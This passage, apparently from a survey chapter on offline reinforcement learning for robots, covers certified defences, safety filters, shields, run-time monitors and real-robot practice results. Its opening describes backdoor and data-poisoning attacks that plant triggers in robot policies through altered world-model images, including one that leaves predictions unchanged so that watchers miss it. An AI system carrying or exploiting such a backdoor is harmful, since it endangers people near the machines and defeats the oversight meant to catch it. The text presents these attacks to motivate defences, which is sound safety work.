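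Checking a supplied model's prediction accuracy might not reveal such a change, as Lambert and colleagues' altered cart model showed.

An attacker can also compromise a policy without changing the world model's weights. *Targeting World Models to Compromise Robot Learning Pipelines* describes an attack that manipulates only the images that go into the model. When the trigger object is in view, the model's predictions break down unless the policy takes the attacker's chosen action, so the policy learns to take it during training. Wang and colleagues describe an attack of this kind that also left the rewards and action labels unchanged, and the trained policy still reacted to the trigger in the original simulator. The backdoor would remain in the policy even if the developer later switched to a clean world model, so the developer would have to find and retrain every policy that learned from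 the altered images.

Some attacks need no access to training. For example, small changes to camera images made simulated agents lose control. But a corrupted prediction matters only if the agent acts on it. In one study in the survey, corrupting a robot system's predictions of the future had little effect on its task performance, while altered camera images impaired a different system that uses its model to plan. In another study, BadWAM, the attack changed the robot's actions but barely changed the predicted future, so someone watching only the predictions could miss it.

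Of all this work, an experiment by Lou and others came closest to the physical world. It tested software that predicts how nearby vehicles will move. They placed objects near a parked car and recorded the scene with a real laser scanner. The objects changed the car's predicted motion and the resulting driving plan, but no vehicle carried out the plan.

None of the studies described here reports such an attack on a deployed physical system, nor does the survey's account of attacks. Such attacks could still have happened, since a good backdoor stays hidden and a company that found one might not disclose it. *COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) cites an industry survey in which companies were much more concerned about data poisoning than about other threats to machine learning.

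### Guarantees against a limited number of changes

COPA is a training method that comes with a certificate. It divides the logged trips into parts, trains a separate policy on each part and lets the policies vote on every action. It assigns each trip to a part based only on that trip, so adding or removing one trip affects only one policy. Replacing a trip counts as two changes, a removal and an addition.

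Suppose 35 of 50 policies vote for a slow descent and 15 for a fast one. Each corrupted policy can shrink the 20-vote lead by two, so nine changes to the log cannot alter the decision. Even a unanimous vote tolerates only about 24 changes, which is reasonable for a log of 1,000 trips, but the arm's two-year log has 10.5 million. Splitting the log into more parts would raise the limit, but each policy would then learn from less data.

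Wu and colleagues can also compute a lower bound on the return by searching every sequence of actions the attacker could cause. This search works only when the agent chooses from a short list of actions and the environment has no randomness, so it can't be used for the arm.

Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, removed both restrictions. They add noise during training so that no single record can influence the policy much, a technique from data privacy called differential privacy. One version of their guarantee is

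J(poisoned) ≥ e^(−ε) · (J(clean) − b · δ)

where J is the expected return after training on the poisoned or clean log, b is the largest possible return and δ is a small probability. The number ε grows with the number of altered records. At ε = 0.69 the guaranteed return is about half the clean one.

The next table shows the trade-offs of both defences in two Atari games. "Changes tolerated" is the number of episodes that can be altered in any way without changing the agent's action, averaged over the steps of the game.

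| Defence | Freeway: score | Freeway: changes tolerated | Breakout: score | Breakout: changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.1 | no guarantee | 385.4 | no guarantee |
| COPA | 16.4 | 10.1 | 325.7 | 6.6 |
| Low noise | 16.9 | 32.6 | 366.6 | 3.2 |
| Medium noise | 16.6 | 58.7 | 320.8 | 7.6 |
| High noise | 16.0 | 102.4 | 268.4 | 16.9 |

At similar scores, the noise method tolerates almost six times as many changes as COPA in Freeway but barely more in Breakout. With medium noise, its guarantee covers changes to 6% of Freeway's 976 logged episodes but only 0.2% of Breakout's 3,648. Liu and colleagues also certify that Freeway's expected return would fall by less than half with 7.17% of episodes poisoned, but a factory could hardly accept a policy that might lose almost half its output.

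*Corruption-robust learning* is a more theoretical approach. Researchers modify the learning algorithm and prove a limit on how far its policy can fall below the best possible one when part of the data is false. Wu and colleagues cite a 2021 proof by Zhang and others that corruption-robust learning is strictly harder offline than online, at least in problems with a simple linear structure. Liu and colleagues point out that these limits usually describe how the loss grows but don't give a number that a developer could calculate for a particular policy.

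All of these guarantees compare a poisoned log with a clean one, so they don't show that a policy trained on the clean log would be safe.

### Tracing records and removing outliers

*Data provenance* is a record of where each item came from, who collected and labelled it, and what happened to it afterwards. Wang and colleagues note that provenance lets a developer trace suspicious behaviour to a source, quarantine that source's data and return to an earlier version, though it doesn't prevent an attack. They also recommend holding new data in a separate store until it passes these checks. If the arm cryptographically signed each trip as it recorded it, later edits would be detectable, but a trip that a hostile operator steered badly would still carry a valid signature.

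Outlier checks look for records that differ from the rest. They catch crude tampering, but BAFFLE and CS-GBA both kept their triggers within the normal range of each sensor. Strict checks also delete rare events that the policy needs to learn from, such as an emergency stop. A filter that removed the most unusual 1% of the arm's 630 million transitions would delete 6.3 million, quite possibly including all ten contacts with a person.

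Knowing who recorded each trip can make COPA's vote more useful, however. If the factory puts all of one operator's trips into the same part of the log, a hostile operator can corrupt only one of the 50 policies, however many trips they recorded. The certificate then covers nine hostile operators instead of nine bad trips, which is a much stronger guarantee. This requires at least 50 operators or other separate sources, and records of who did what that the attacker can't edit.

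## Safeguards around the policy at run time

No training method described so far can guarantee that a policy will never take a dangerous action. Engineers therefore put safeguards around the trained policy and aim to make the whole system reliable. In a table of methods and their guarantees, Schoellig and colleagues list "none intrinsic" for model-free reinforcement learning, and the guarantees they list for model-based reinforcement learning come from additions such as safety filters.

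A safeguard is easier to analyse than the policy because it has much less to do. The factory arm's policy has to find, grasp and place thousands of different parts, while its safeguard may only have to keep the gripper away from people. The safeguard can also stay the same when developers retrain the policy.

### Checking each action before it happens

A *safety filter* sits between the policy and the motors. In every control step:

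1. The policy proposes an action.
2. The filter predicts the state that this action would lead to.
3. It checks whether a fallback, such as full braking, could still prevent harm from that state.
4. If so, the motors carry out the proposed action. If not, the filter replaces it with the fallback or with a safer action.

The filter looks beyond the action itself because a harmless movement can leave the arm going too fast to stop.

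The fallback must also lead somewhere safe. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) calls a state recoverable if the fallback avoids every failure from there and ends in a condition it can maintain indefinitely, such as standing still. One step of the fallback from a recoverable state always leads to another recoverable state. A filter that accepts only actions leading to recoverable states can therefore always use the fallback safely, whatever the policy proposes. If the fallback is a simple braking controller, engineers can verify it without analysing the neural network.

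### A braking example

Suppose the gripper is moving towards a technician at speed v, from a distance d, and can decelerate at a maximum rate a. It needs v²/(2a) to stop, so its safety margin is

h = d − v²/(2a)

A *control barrier function* is a margin like this one, which is at least zero in safe states. The filter accepts only actions that satisfy

h(next state) ≥ (1 − α) · h(present state)

where α is a number between 0 and 1 that the designers choose. A margin that starts at zero or above can then never become negative. A smaller α makes the arm slow down earlier.

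At 2 metres per second and a maximum deceleration of 5 m/s², the arm needs 0.4 metres to stop. If the technician is 1 metre away, the margin is 0.6 metres. The policy outputs an action that would keep the arm at the same speed for a tenth of a second, reducing the margin to 0.4 metres. With α = 0.2, the margin after this step must be at least 0.48 metres, so the filter rejects the action. Slowing to 1.81 m/s by the end of the step would just satisfy the condition.

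Full braking always satisfies the filter's condition, because the distance to the technician and the distance needed to stop shrink by the same amount. The filter therefore always has at least one acceptable action.

### Reachability analysis and shields

The braking formula covers one gripper moving in a straight line. *Reachability analysis* does the same job for more complicated machines. Designers mark the failure states, and an algorithm works backwards to find every state from which failure is unavoidable. It solves

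V(s) = min { ℓ(s), max V(s′) }

Here ℓ(s) is the margin in the current state, such as the distance to the nearest person, and it is negative once a failure has happened. The maximum is over all available actions, each leading to a next state s′. The equation resembles the Bellman equation, but it keeps the smallest margin along the way instead of adding up rewards, so later success cannot offset a collision. If an arm is moving at 2 m/s towards a technician 0.3 metres away and needs 0.4 metres to stop, V is already negative even though the arm has not touched anyone.

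Exact solutions are feasible only for small problems. An arm with six joints has six positions and six speeds, so a grid with 100 values for each would have 10²⁴ cells. For such machines, engineers approximate V with a neural network, which weakens the guarantee.

A *shield* enforces a formal rule, such as "the gripper stays out of the hatch area until the hatch is closed". Engineers describe the relevant part of the factory as a finite set of states and compute, for each state, the actions after which the rule can still be kept. The policy may choose only from these actions. A probabilistic shield also permits actions with a small risk of breaking the rule, up to a threshold.

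### What the guarantees assume

All these guarantees apply to a model of the machine and its surroundings. The table shows how the stopping distance from 2 m/s grows as the filter's simplifying assumptions are removed one by one.

| Assumption dropped | Distance needed |
|---|---|
| None: perfect sensors, no delay, full braking, motionless technician | 0.40 m |
| Braking starts after a delay of 0.15 seconds | 0.70 m |
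| The distance sensor may be off by 5 cm | 0.75 m |
| The brakes deliver 4 m/s² instead of 5 | 0.85 m |
| The technician walks towards the arm at 1.6 m/s | 1.89 m |

A filter based on the first row could let the arm hit someone under ordinary conditions. A filter that allows for everything in the table needs almost five times the distance and would limit the arm to about 1 m/s whenever a technician was a metre away.

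Schoellig and colleagues describe treating errors in a learned model as either a disturbance of limited size or a probability distribution. Either way, the safety guarantee fails if the real errors are larger than the designers assumed, or if the sensors fail to detect a technician.

### Safety filters inside a world model

Some failures, such as spilling the contents of a bag, are easy to see but hard to write as a formula. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) introduced *latent safety filters* for such cases. These filters work on the latent state, which is a world model's compressed version of the camera images. A classifier trained on labelled images recognises failures in the latent state. Reinforcement learning inside the world model then approximates V and produces a fallback policy.

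In one simulated task, an arm had to lift a block from between two others without knocking them over. In one recorded attempt, the estimate of V turned negative at step 14, as the blocks began to tip, and the classifier detected the failure at step 28, when they had fallen. Over 50 attempts, the filter reduced failures from 36% to 20%.

Nakamura and colleagues also tested the filter on a real robot arm lifting an open bag of Skittles. A deliberately weak policy spilled some in 11 of 15 attempts without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it. Three of those four spills involved a single sweet each. The improvement is clear, but with so few attempts, the 95% interval for the remaining spill rate runs from 8% to 55%.

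The filter also worked on Skittles bags of other colours, but it failed to prevent spills from the stiffer bags of plain and peanut M&Ms. With the plain M&Ms, it intervened before the spill but could not stop it. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that the method has no formal guarantee, because the world model, the classifier and the estimate of V can all be wrong. The method also needs examples of failure. Their data included 150 attempts that spilled sweets, but a factory could not collect comparable data on an arm hitting a technician.

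Errors in a world model can also cause the filter to allow unsafe actions. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) show a simulated car driving into a hazard missing from the training data. The model predicts that the car will jump to a safe place, so a filter using that prediction would let it continue. The researchers count a prediction as a failure when the members of an ensemble disagree too much about it, and the fallback policy learns to avoid these situations too.

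They tested this on a simulated arm that pulled the middle block out of a stack of three, from 1,000 starting positions:

| Filter | Success | Failure | Ran out of time | Time filter was active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Ordinary latent filter | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Filter that avoids uncertain predictions | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| Same, but also counting random noise as uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

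The last version failed least often, but only because it left more than a quarter of the attempts unfinished. Filters trained with the conservative losses of CQL and COMBO did worse, with failure rates of 33% and 41%.

A failure rate of 20% is still far too high for a factory. The statistical guarantee from Seo and colleagues limits how often the filter mistakes a familiar situation for an unfamiliar one, but not how often it misses a danger.

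Ordinary latent filters also need retraining for each new hazard. *AnySafe* (2025) removes this need by letting a user specify a hazard with an image at run time.

### When the filter cannot see the hazard

A latent filter can react only to information that remains after compression. Mootz and colleagues tested this with a simulated ball in a maze that contained one randomly placed block. The block appeared in the camera images but not in the ball's position and speed readings.

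One filter used the world model's latent state, a second used a world model whose training included safety labels, and a third used a separate image network trained only on those labels. *Conformal calibration* on about 600 earlier hazardous actions set each filter's threshold so that a new hazardous action would have at most a 2% chance of being accepted.

All three filters accepted about 2% of hazardous actions overall, as intended. But the filter on the ordinary world model accepted 15% of the hazards caused by the block, compared with 3% for the separate network. Another test used 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action was safe in one and hazardous in the other. The ordinary filter distinguished none of the pairs, while the separate network distinguished 86%. A guarantee about the average hazard can therefore hold even when the filter can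 barely detect one kind of hazard.

The filters also differed in how much they got in the way of the task:

| Filter | Goals reached | Stopped before the goal | Hit a wall or the block |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 0% | 48% |
| Ordinary world model | 39% | 61% | 4% |
| World model trained with safety labels | 32% | 68% | 1% |
| Separate safety network | 72% | 22% | 7% |

The first two columns of results cover the 109 episodes in which the ball could reach its goal, and the last covers all 150. The separate network prevented most collisions without reducing the number of goals reached, although it allowed slightly more collisions than the other two filters.

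The 2% limit applies to each hazardous action, so the risk accumulates over an episode. About 17% of the random actions in the logged data were hazardous. At that rate, about one action in 300 would be hazardous and still pass the filter, and the chance of at least one such action in a 60-action episode would be about 18% if the errors were independent. The guarantee also depends on new hazards resembling those used for calibration. Mootz and colleagues calibrated on random actions and leave the extension to a planner's actions for future work.

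### A shield built from logged data

Shields normally require a known model of the environment. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) builds the model from the log instead. The method counts how often each action led to each next state, puts an interval around every estimated probability, and calculates each action's risk using the worst probabilities within those intervals. The shield removes every action whose worst-case risk exceeds a threshold.

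The shield can be combined with SPIBB, which falls back on the old policy where data are scarce. The shielded version first removes risky actions from the old policy, so the fallback no longer includes them.

The intervals extend this far on either side of the estimate:

√( ln(2/δ) / (2N) )

N is the number of times the log shows that action in that state, and δ is the permitted chance that the interval is wrong. Suppose the arm's model has 1,000 possible transitions and designers accept a 10% chance that at least one interval is wrong. Dividing that chance equally among the transitions gives a δ of 0.0001. If an action has 1,000 records and none ended in contact with a person, its worst-case contact rate is still about 7%. Reducing that to one in 10,000 would take about 500 million such records. An exact calculation for actions with no recorded contacts would need only about 92,000. Galesloot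 and colleagues note that tighter methods than theirs may be possible.

They tested the method on four simulated problems, repeating each experiment 1,000 times. In the largest, a maze with two moving ghosts and about 118,000 states, the worst 1% of shielded runs did better than the average unshielded run at every log size. Shielding helped most when data were scarce, but it could make policies too cautious. On a grid with holes in the ice, shielded policies trained on small logs avoided the holes but never reached the goal.

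The method assumes that designers know which states are unsafe and which transitions are possible. Its guarantee also does not limit the policy's total risk, because the shield calculates each action's risk as if the safest possible actions would follow and does not count risks already taken. With a threshold of 1%, it could permit an action with a 0.9% risk at each of 60 steps, for a total risk of 42%. The experiments used thresholds of 1% for the maze and 20% for the other three problems.

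*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also estimates the transition probabilities from samples, but its shield protects the agent during live training as well. The paper proves, under mild assumptions, that the shield permits every policy that is safe in all plausible models.

### Monitors for unfamiliar scenes and failing tasks

A *run-time monitor* watches for signs of trouble and raises an alarm. One kind detects unfamiliar input, for example by measuring how much an ensemble's predictions of what will happen next differ. Another kind checks progress, and might raise an alarm if the arm has closed its gripper three times without touching a part, or if a trip that normally takes six seconds has lasted twelve.

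Monitors for unfamiliar input and monitors for task progress are both useful because a policy can fail even in a familiar scene. For example, a robot might repeat the same failed grasp under normal lighting, which a monitor for unfamiliar input would not detect. A progress monitor would detect the problem after a few attempts, but it would be too slow to prevent a collision.

Every monitor has to balance missed dangers against false alarms. Seo and colleagues measured both in a simulated driving task in which the training data contained no failures. They changed the level of uncertainty at which their system treated a situation as dangerous:

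| Threshold | Unsafe states missed | Safe states flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter | 4% | 15% |
| Calibrated on familiar data | 5% | 7% |
| Looser | 57% | 2% |

The looser threshold avoided some false alarms but missed more than half the unsafe states. A developer who tested it only on safe driving would see that it raised fewer false alarms, but not that it missed unsafe states.

Seo and colleagues point out that a robot can detect an unfamiliar situation without having a way to get out of it, so they train a fallback policy together with the detector.

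### How much several layers add

If a policy fails once in 100 attempts and a monitor catches 99% of its failures, one attempt in 10,000 ends in an uncaught failure. Multiplying the two rates this way works only if the monitor is equally good at catching every kind of failure.

Suppose instead that a tenth of the policy's failures come from a flaw the monitor shares, such as relying on a camera that can't see shiny parts. The monitor misses all of those failures, which is 100 per 100,000 attempts. It catches 99% of the rest, missing another nine per 100,000. The total is 109 per 100,000, or about one in 900.

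| Failures caused by a shared error | Monitor catches 99% of the others | Monitor catches 99.9% of the others |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 9,100 |
| 10% | 1 in 920 | 1 in 990 |

When a tenth of failures come from an error that the policy and its monitor share, cutting the monitor's misses among the other failures by 90% barely helps. Removing the shared error helps far more. A filter that uses the planner's own world model repeats that model's errors, as the maze experiment showed. A separate network reduces this problem, but it still depends on the same camera. A light beam across the hatch, wired directly to the brakes, uses neither the camera nor the training data.

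Engineers have to test the layers together because testing them separately would not reveal a shared error. This is especially important in conditions likely to affect both layers, such as glare or a dirty lens.

### Needless stops, handovers and machines that cannot stop

Safeguards also interrupt good work. If a monitor raises a false alarm on 1% of good trips, the factory arm stops for false alarms about six times an hour. When the policy fails once in 100 trips, about half the alarms are real. If retraining reduces failures to one in 10,000 trips, only about one alarm in 100 is real, and technicians may start to ignore the alarms or switch the monitor off. The monitor's false alarm rate therefore needs to fall as the policy improves.

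Some systems hand control to a person when an alarm sounds. This works for a jammed part, which can wait, but not for a fast collision. An arm moving at 2 m/s reaches someone a metre away in half a second, before most people could notice the danger and press a button. On a motorway, a car at 30 m/s travels 300 metres in the ten seconds its driver might need to look up and understand the situation. The system must be able to operate safely on its own for at least as long as the handover takes.

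Stopping isn't always safe either. A car that brakes to a halt in the middle lane of a motorway creates a new danger, and a walking robot that loses power falls over. Here the fallback has to perform a simpler version of the task, such as driving to the hard shoulder or lowering the robot to the ground. The cooling plant of a data centre can't switch off, because the servers would overheat. Its operators could fall back on the conventional controller that previously ran the plant, but they would have to keep maintaining and testing it even if the learned policy ran without trouble for years.

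## Practice on real robots after offline training

A safety filter can stop a bad grasp, but it doesn't change the policy, so the robot will try the same grasp again. Correcting the policy requires data on its own mistakes, and a log of someone else's behaviour contains few of them. Many robotics groups therefore train a first policy on logged data, then let the robot practise the task and learn from its own attempts, which is called *offline-to-online* reinforcement learning.

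Training on logged data first makes practice on the real robot feasible. If the factory arm began with random motor commands, it might not place a single part all week, and without rewards it would have nothing to learn from. A policy that already places 70% of its parts produces 420 successes and 180 failures an hour, so the training algorithm can compare the attempts that worked with those that didn't.

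### Copying, improving offline and practising live

Training usually starts with a policy learning to copy people who steer the robot by remote control. The policy moves sensibly from the start, but it also picks up the operators' habits. Lei, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *RL-100* that remote control adds delays and encourages slow, cautious movements. Copying also doesn't teach the policy which actions lead to failure.

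Offline reinforcement learning then uses the recorded rewards to remove common mistakes, but it can't check the value of an action that nobody recorded.

Live practice provides that check and reveals failures that only the new policy causes. But it wears out the robot, and somebody usually has to put the objects back after each attempt. Learning also becomes slow once failures are rare, and a hazard that never comes up at the practice station has no effect on training.

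In some systems, a person takes over the controls when the robot is about to fail. The corrections give the policy examples of recovery, which logs from careful operators mostly lack. Lei and colleagues describe an earlier system of this kind, HIL-SERL, which reached perfect success rates on a range of tasks, including some that required two arms. They note that the HIL-SERL experiments typically restricted the robot's movements, for example by limiting how far the wrist could turn, and focused on short tasks. In November 2025, the US robotics company Physical Intelligence presented a related method, Recap, which trains on demonstrations, human corrections and the robot's own attempts. The company reported that Recap roughly halved the failure rate on some of its hardest tasks.

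### Why performance can drop when practice begins

A policy often gets worse, sometimes badly, when live learning starts. One cause is *miscalibrated* value estimates, which may rank the recorded actions correctly but be too high or too low compared with real returns.

Suppose a pessimistic offline method rates the arm's usual grasp at 0.40, although it succeeds 90% of the time. During practice, the arm tries a clumsier grasp that works 60% of the time, and after some successes the network correctly rates it at about 0.60. Because the usual grasp is still rated 0.40, the policy switches to the worse one. Failures rise from 60 an hour to 240 until training corrects the estimate for the usual grasp. An estimate that is too high also causes extra failures until enough of them have lowered it.

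Bozkurt and colleagues list several methods for this setting. One of them, calibrated Q-learning (Cal-QL), keeps the pessimistic penalty but stops it from pushing value estimates below the return that the logged behaviour earned. If the old controller succeeded 80% of the time, the usual grasp would keep a value of about 0.80 or more, and the clumsy grasp would no longer look better. Cal-QL doesn't make practice predictable, since Bozkurt and colleagues had used it to pretrain some of the policies that progressed erratically in their swimming task.

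Another precaution is to limit how much each round of training can change the policy. *Proximal policy optimisation* (PPO) maximises the average of

min( ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

Here ρ is the action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. A is the *advantage*, an estimate of how much better the action is than the policy's average in that state. The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, if an action with a positive advantage had a probability of 10%, raising it above 12% doesn't increase the objective any further. This limits the harm a wrong estimate can do before new attempts reveal the error.

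### RL-100's eight tasks

RL-100 uses this clipped objective both offline and live. Lei and colleagues tested it on eight tasks with real robot arms. The table shows the success rates after each stage, with 50 trials per task in the first two columns of results:

| Task | Copying demonstrations | After offline training | After live practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a T-shaped block | 64% | 90% | 100% |
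| Bowling | 80% | 88% | 100% |
| Pouring | 48% | 92% | 100% |
| Folding a towel | 68% | 94% | 100% |
| Unscrewing | 70% | 94% | 100% |
| Orange juicing: placing | 88% | 94% | 100% |
| Orange juicing: removal | 76% | 86% | 100% |
| Folding a box | 48% | 96% | 100% |
| Average | 67.8% | 91.8% | 100% |

During the offline stage, the robot ran the improved policy after each round of training and added the results to the data. Across all tasks, people gave 804 demonstrations in 12.5 hours, and the robots made 3,965 attempts in 45 hours for the offline stage and another 3,037 in 39.5 hours of live practice. The 91.8% therefore came from repeated offline training on a growing dataset, which is easier than learning from one old log.

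Before accepting an offline update, RL-100 runs the candidate policy in a learned model of the environment and adds up the value estimates over the simulated run. The candidate replaces the current policy only if its total is at least 5% higher than the current policy's. Lei and colleagues added this check because repeated updates based on overestimated values can make performance drop sharply.

The margin protects against small errors, but not against a mistake shared by the learned model and the value estimates, since both are based on the same data as the update. The real attempts between rounds are a stronger protection because they show whether the predicted improvement happened.

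During live practice on the bowling task, performance did not fall below its offline level, and the policy succeeded consistently after about 190 attempts. The finished policies succeeded in all 450 final trials. A faster version, which computes each action in one step instead of ten, succeeded in all 550 trials on seven tasks. The researchers did not test the faster version on removing the orange, because it made sudden jumps in the arm's position worse and they considered the test unsafe.

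The thousand successes in a row are spread across eight tasks and two versions of the policy. Most combinations of task and policy had 50 trials, so by the rule of three their failure rates could be as high as about 6%. The most tested combination, the fast policy for folding towels, succeeded 250 times, so its failure rate is probably below 1.2%. The team counted its own results, and on every task except block-pushing, a person pressed a key during training to mark each success.

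Lei and colleagues also tested the policies under changed conditions without retraining them. Success averaged 90% across six changes. It was 90% when the robot poured water instead of nuts, 80% with extra objects around the T-shaped block, and 80% on an unfamiliar towel shape. When people pulled at the towel, dragged the block or tapped the box during the task, success averaged 96%. For three larger changes, the researchers gave the policies another one to three hours of practice. Success then reached 100% on a different towel and on a reversed arrangement of bowling pins, but only 60% when pouring into a new container.

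The article's main text gives no trial counts for these tests. Every individual result is a multiple of 10%, which would fit ten trials per test. Even with ten successes out of ten, the true failure rate could be as high as 26%. The juicing robot served customers in a shopping mall for about seven hours without a failure. By the rule of three, it could still fail as often as about once every two hours.

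### Harm during practice

A robot that explores will sometimes break things, even if its final policy is excellent. In *Failure-Aware RL*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) try to reduce failures that require a person to intervene, such as a broken glass or an object out of reach.

Operators first record three kinds of demonstration: successful attempts, escapes from near-failures, and failures. A world model learns from the successes and failures, while a separate *recovery policy* learns from the escapes. During practice, the world model works as a *safety critic*. Before each action, it imagines the next few steps and computes

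risk = c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …

where cᵢ is the predicted chance of a failure i steps ahead and γ makes later failures count less. If the risk exceeds a threshold, the recovery policy chooses the action instead. With γ = 0.9 and predicted chances of 0, 0.1 and 0.3, the risk is 0.33, so a threshold of 0.3 would trigger a recovery. This is a safety filter used during training, and the task policy also learns from the attempts in which it stepped in.

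The researchers tested the method on a real robot arm with three tasks. The arm pushed an object, which they treated as fragile, to a target behind a wall, pushed another past a decorative flower that a person kept moving, and kicked a ball across uneven turf. Over 50 practice episodes per task, it produced an average of 73.1% fewer failures than Uni-O4, the method it builds on, which has no such safeguard. The researchers counted failing combinations of state and action, so one long failure can count several times. The number of broken objects may therefore have fallen by more or less than that percentage.

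The method's reported 11.3% improvement is the average increase in return from before practice to after it, not an advantage over training without the safeguard. Uni-O4's returns rose by about 15%, but from lower starting points. After practice, the policies trained with the safeguard were ahead on two tasks and slightly behind on the wall task. These results are good evidence that practice can become much less destructive without losing its benefit, at least in short runs.

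In longer simulated runs of a million practice steps, the method reduced the number of episodes with a failure by 43.6% on average across four tasks, but 879 such episodes remained on the best task and 3,393 on the worst. Looking ahead with the world model clearly helped, because replacing it with a simpler risk estimate raised the number on the best task from 879 to 1,687.

Like latent safety filters, the method needs examples of failure. For the real tasks, operators deliberately steered the arm into the kinds of failure it was likely to encounter. This would be unacceptable if the failures were injuries.

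### Humanoid's bottles and totes

Humanoid's *KinetIQ Ascend*, a post from a company that builds robots for factories and warehouses, describes live practice with PPO on two-armed robots that had first learned by imitation:

| Task | Success before | Success after | Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking a bottle from a cluttered tote and handing it to a person | 80% | 98% | about 3 days |
| Lifting a tote with both arms | 77.6% | 98.9% | about 4 days |

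In the bottle task, an attempt failed if the person didn't have the bottle within 30 seconds or if the robot reported a pick it hadn't made, so the robot could miss several grasps and still succeed. On a third task, moving steel rings to a conveyor, output rose by 42%, mostly because of faster movement. The success rate of individual grasps rose only from 60% to 67%.

Reinforcement learning very probably caused the improvements with the bottles and totes, because the new policy did better than the old one under the same conditions. Humanoid ran the old policy in about a tenth of the attempts throughout practice, which made this comparison possible. The comparison matters because conditions on a real robot change over time. In one run, the average reward rose from about 0.6 to 0.75, but the old policy's results rose just as much, so practice had achieved nothing.

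Humanoid counted the successes itself and does not state the number of trials in its text. If the 98% came from 50 trials, the true rate could be anywhere from 89% to nearly 100%. The company is aiming for 99.9% and says more robot time alone should be enough, because its simulated runs reach 100% and its real runs have followed the same curve so far. This is optimistic, because going from 98% to 99.9% means removing 19 of every 20 remaining failures, and some of these may have causes that the simulator leaves out.

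Practice also strains the robots. Humanoid describes collisions and large forces as routine. Its robots stop when the force at the wrist exceeds a limit, then run their last commands in reverse to pull the arm back. A stop ends the attempt without a reward, so the policy learns to avoid strong contact, and stops become less frequent during training.

### AGIBOT's tablet line

AGIBOT, a robot maker in Shanghai, reported a much higher success rate of 99.99% over more than 64 hours, with an output of 17,625 (AGIBOT, 2026). From 23 to 28 June 2026, eight of its robots worked at a factory in Nanchang owned by Longcheer Technology, an electronics manufacturer. They took tablets from a conveyor, put them into testing machines and sorted them afterwards.

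The company did not define success or say who counted. It broadcast the run live, which would have made a long stoppage hard to hide, but none of the reports mentions an independent count. It is also unclear what the percentage refers to. Ziniu News' *机器人工厂实地打工！智元精灵G2六天全透明直播产线作业成功率99.99%* (2026) treats 17,625 as the number of operations, while AGIBOT lists 64,828 tasks separately from the output.

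| If 99.99% refers to | Approximate failures | 95% interval for the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 17,625 units | 2 | 0.001% to 0.04% |
| 64,828 tasks | 6 | 0.003% to 0.02% |

Either range is far below the 2% failure rate at Xiaomi's nut station, but it applies to one job under one set of conditions.

*China's AgiBot Ships 15,000th Humanoid Robot as Factory Livestream Test Concludes* (Zhang, 2026) describes one publicly known failure, in which a robot lost communication with a testing machine and two tablets ended up stacked together, so a person had to step in. The robot moved to another station and resumed work about two minutes later. A success rate doesn't measure such lost time. In April, AGIBOT (2026) put the loss from downtime on this line at below 4%, and 4% of an 11-hour working day is 26 minutes.

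The evidence that reinforcement learning produced the 99.99% figure is weak. AGIBOT doesn't mention reinforcement learning in its June release. In its April release, it credits simulation, reinforcement learning and computing on the robot, and gives a success rate of "over 99%". (The copy carried by the news agency AAP says "over 99.9%", which implies a failure rate below 0.1% rather than below 1%.) The Robot Report's *AgiBot deploys its Real-World Reinforcement Learning system* (2025) covers an earlier pilot with Longcheer, but nothing published shows that the June robots used the same system.

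Ordinary engineering clearly contributed. According to Zhang, engineers found and fixed about 60 problems after the robots arrived at the factory in December. Some were sensor errors that made robots collide. Others were mismatched communication protocols that lost commands, a problem that better training of the policy would not have fixed.

### Unfamiliar materials and people nearby

These results are evidence that learned policies can sometimes be reliable enough for physical work. RL-100 and Humanoid show that practice on real robots can remove most of the failures left after imitation, and AGIBOT's run suggests that a complete system with learned parts can fail less than once in a thousand attempts. All of these results come from narrow tasks that the robots repeated many times.

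Where researchers have measured it, reliability is much lower in varied settings. RL-100's policies went from never failing to failing about one time in ten when Lei and colleagues changed a surface, a shape or a material. They still plan to test clutter, hidden objects, shiny or transparent materials and changing light, all of which are common in factories. Humanoid's robot practised only with bottles, and afterwards moved 40% more snack cans per hour but only 13% more soft bags.

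Factories that use such robots report the same limits. Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) describes robots from Aitu, a sewing technology company, that separate pieces of fabric with a claimed success rate of 97% on one type of fabric for one product. Aitu's general manager calls adapting to unfamiliar materials a key unsolved problem. Longcheer's head of robotics told Zhang that engineers still have to train the robots for every new application.

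There is even less evidence about safety near people. AGIBOT's robots shared a production line with workers, Humanoid's robot handed bottles to a person, and people deliberately disturbed RL-100's robots, but none of these sources reports a rate of harmful contact. Even if nobody was hurt during AGIBOT's 64 hours, by the rule of three the injury rate could still be as high as one every 21 hours of running the line. That is tens of thousands of times higher than the SIL 2 limit for an emergency stop.

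Continued practice after delivery would make safety harder to demonstrate. Humanoid wants its robots to keep learning at customers' sites and to treat each supervisor's intervention as a failure to avoid. This would focus training on the failures that occur in real use. It also fits Ni and colleagues' view of an offline policy as a starting point. But the factory would need either a new safety test after every update or a separate safeguard that learning cannot alter.
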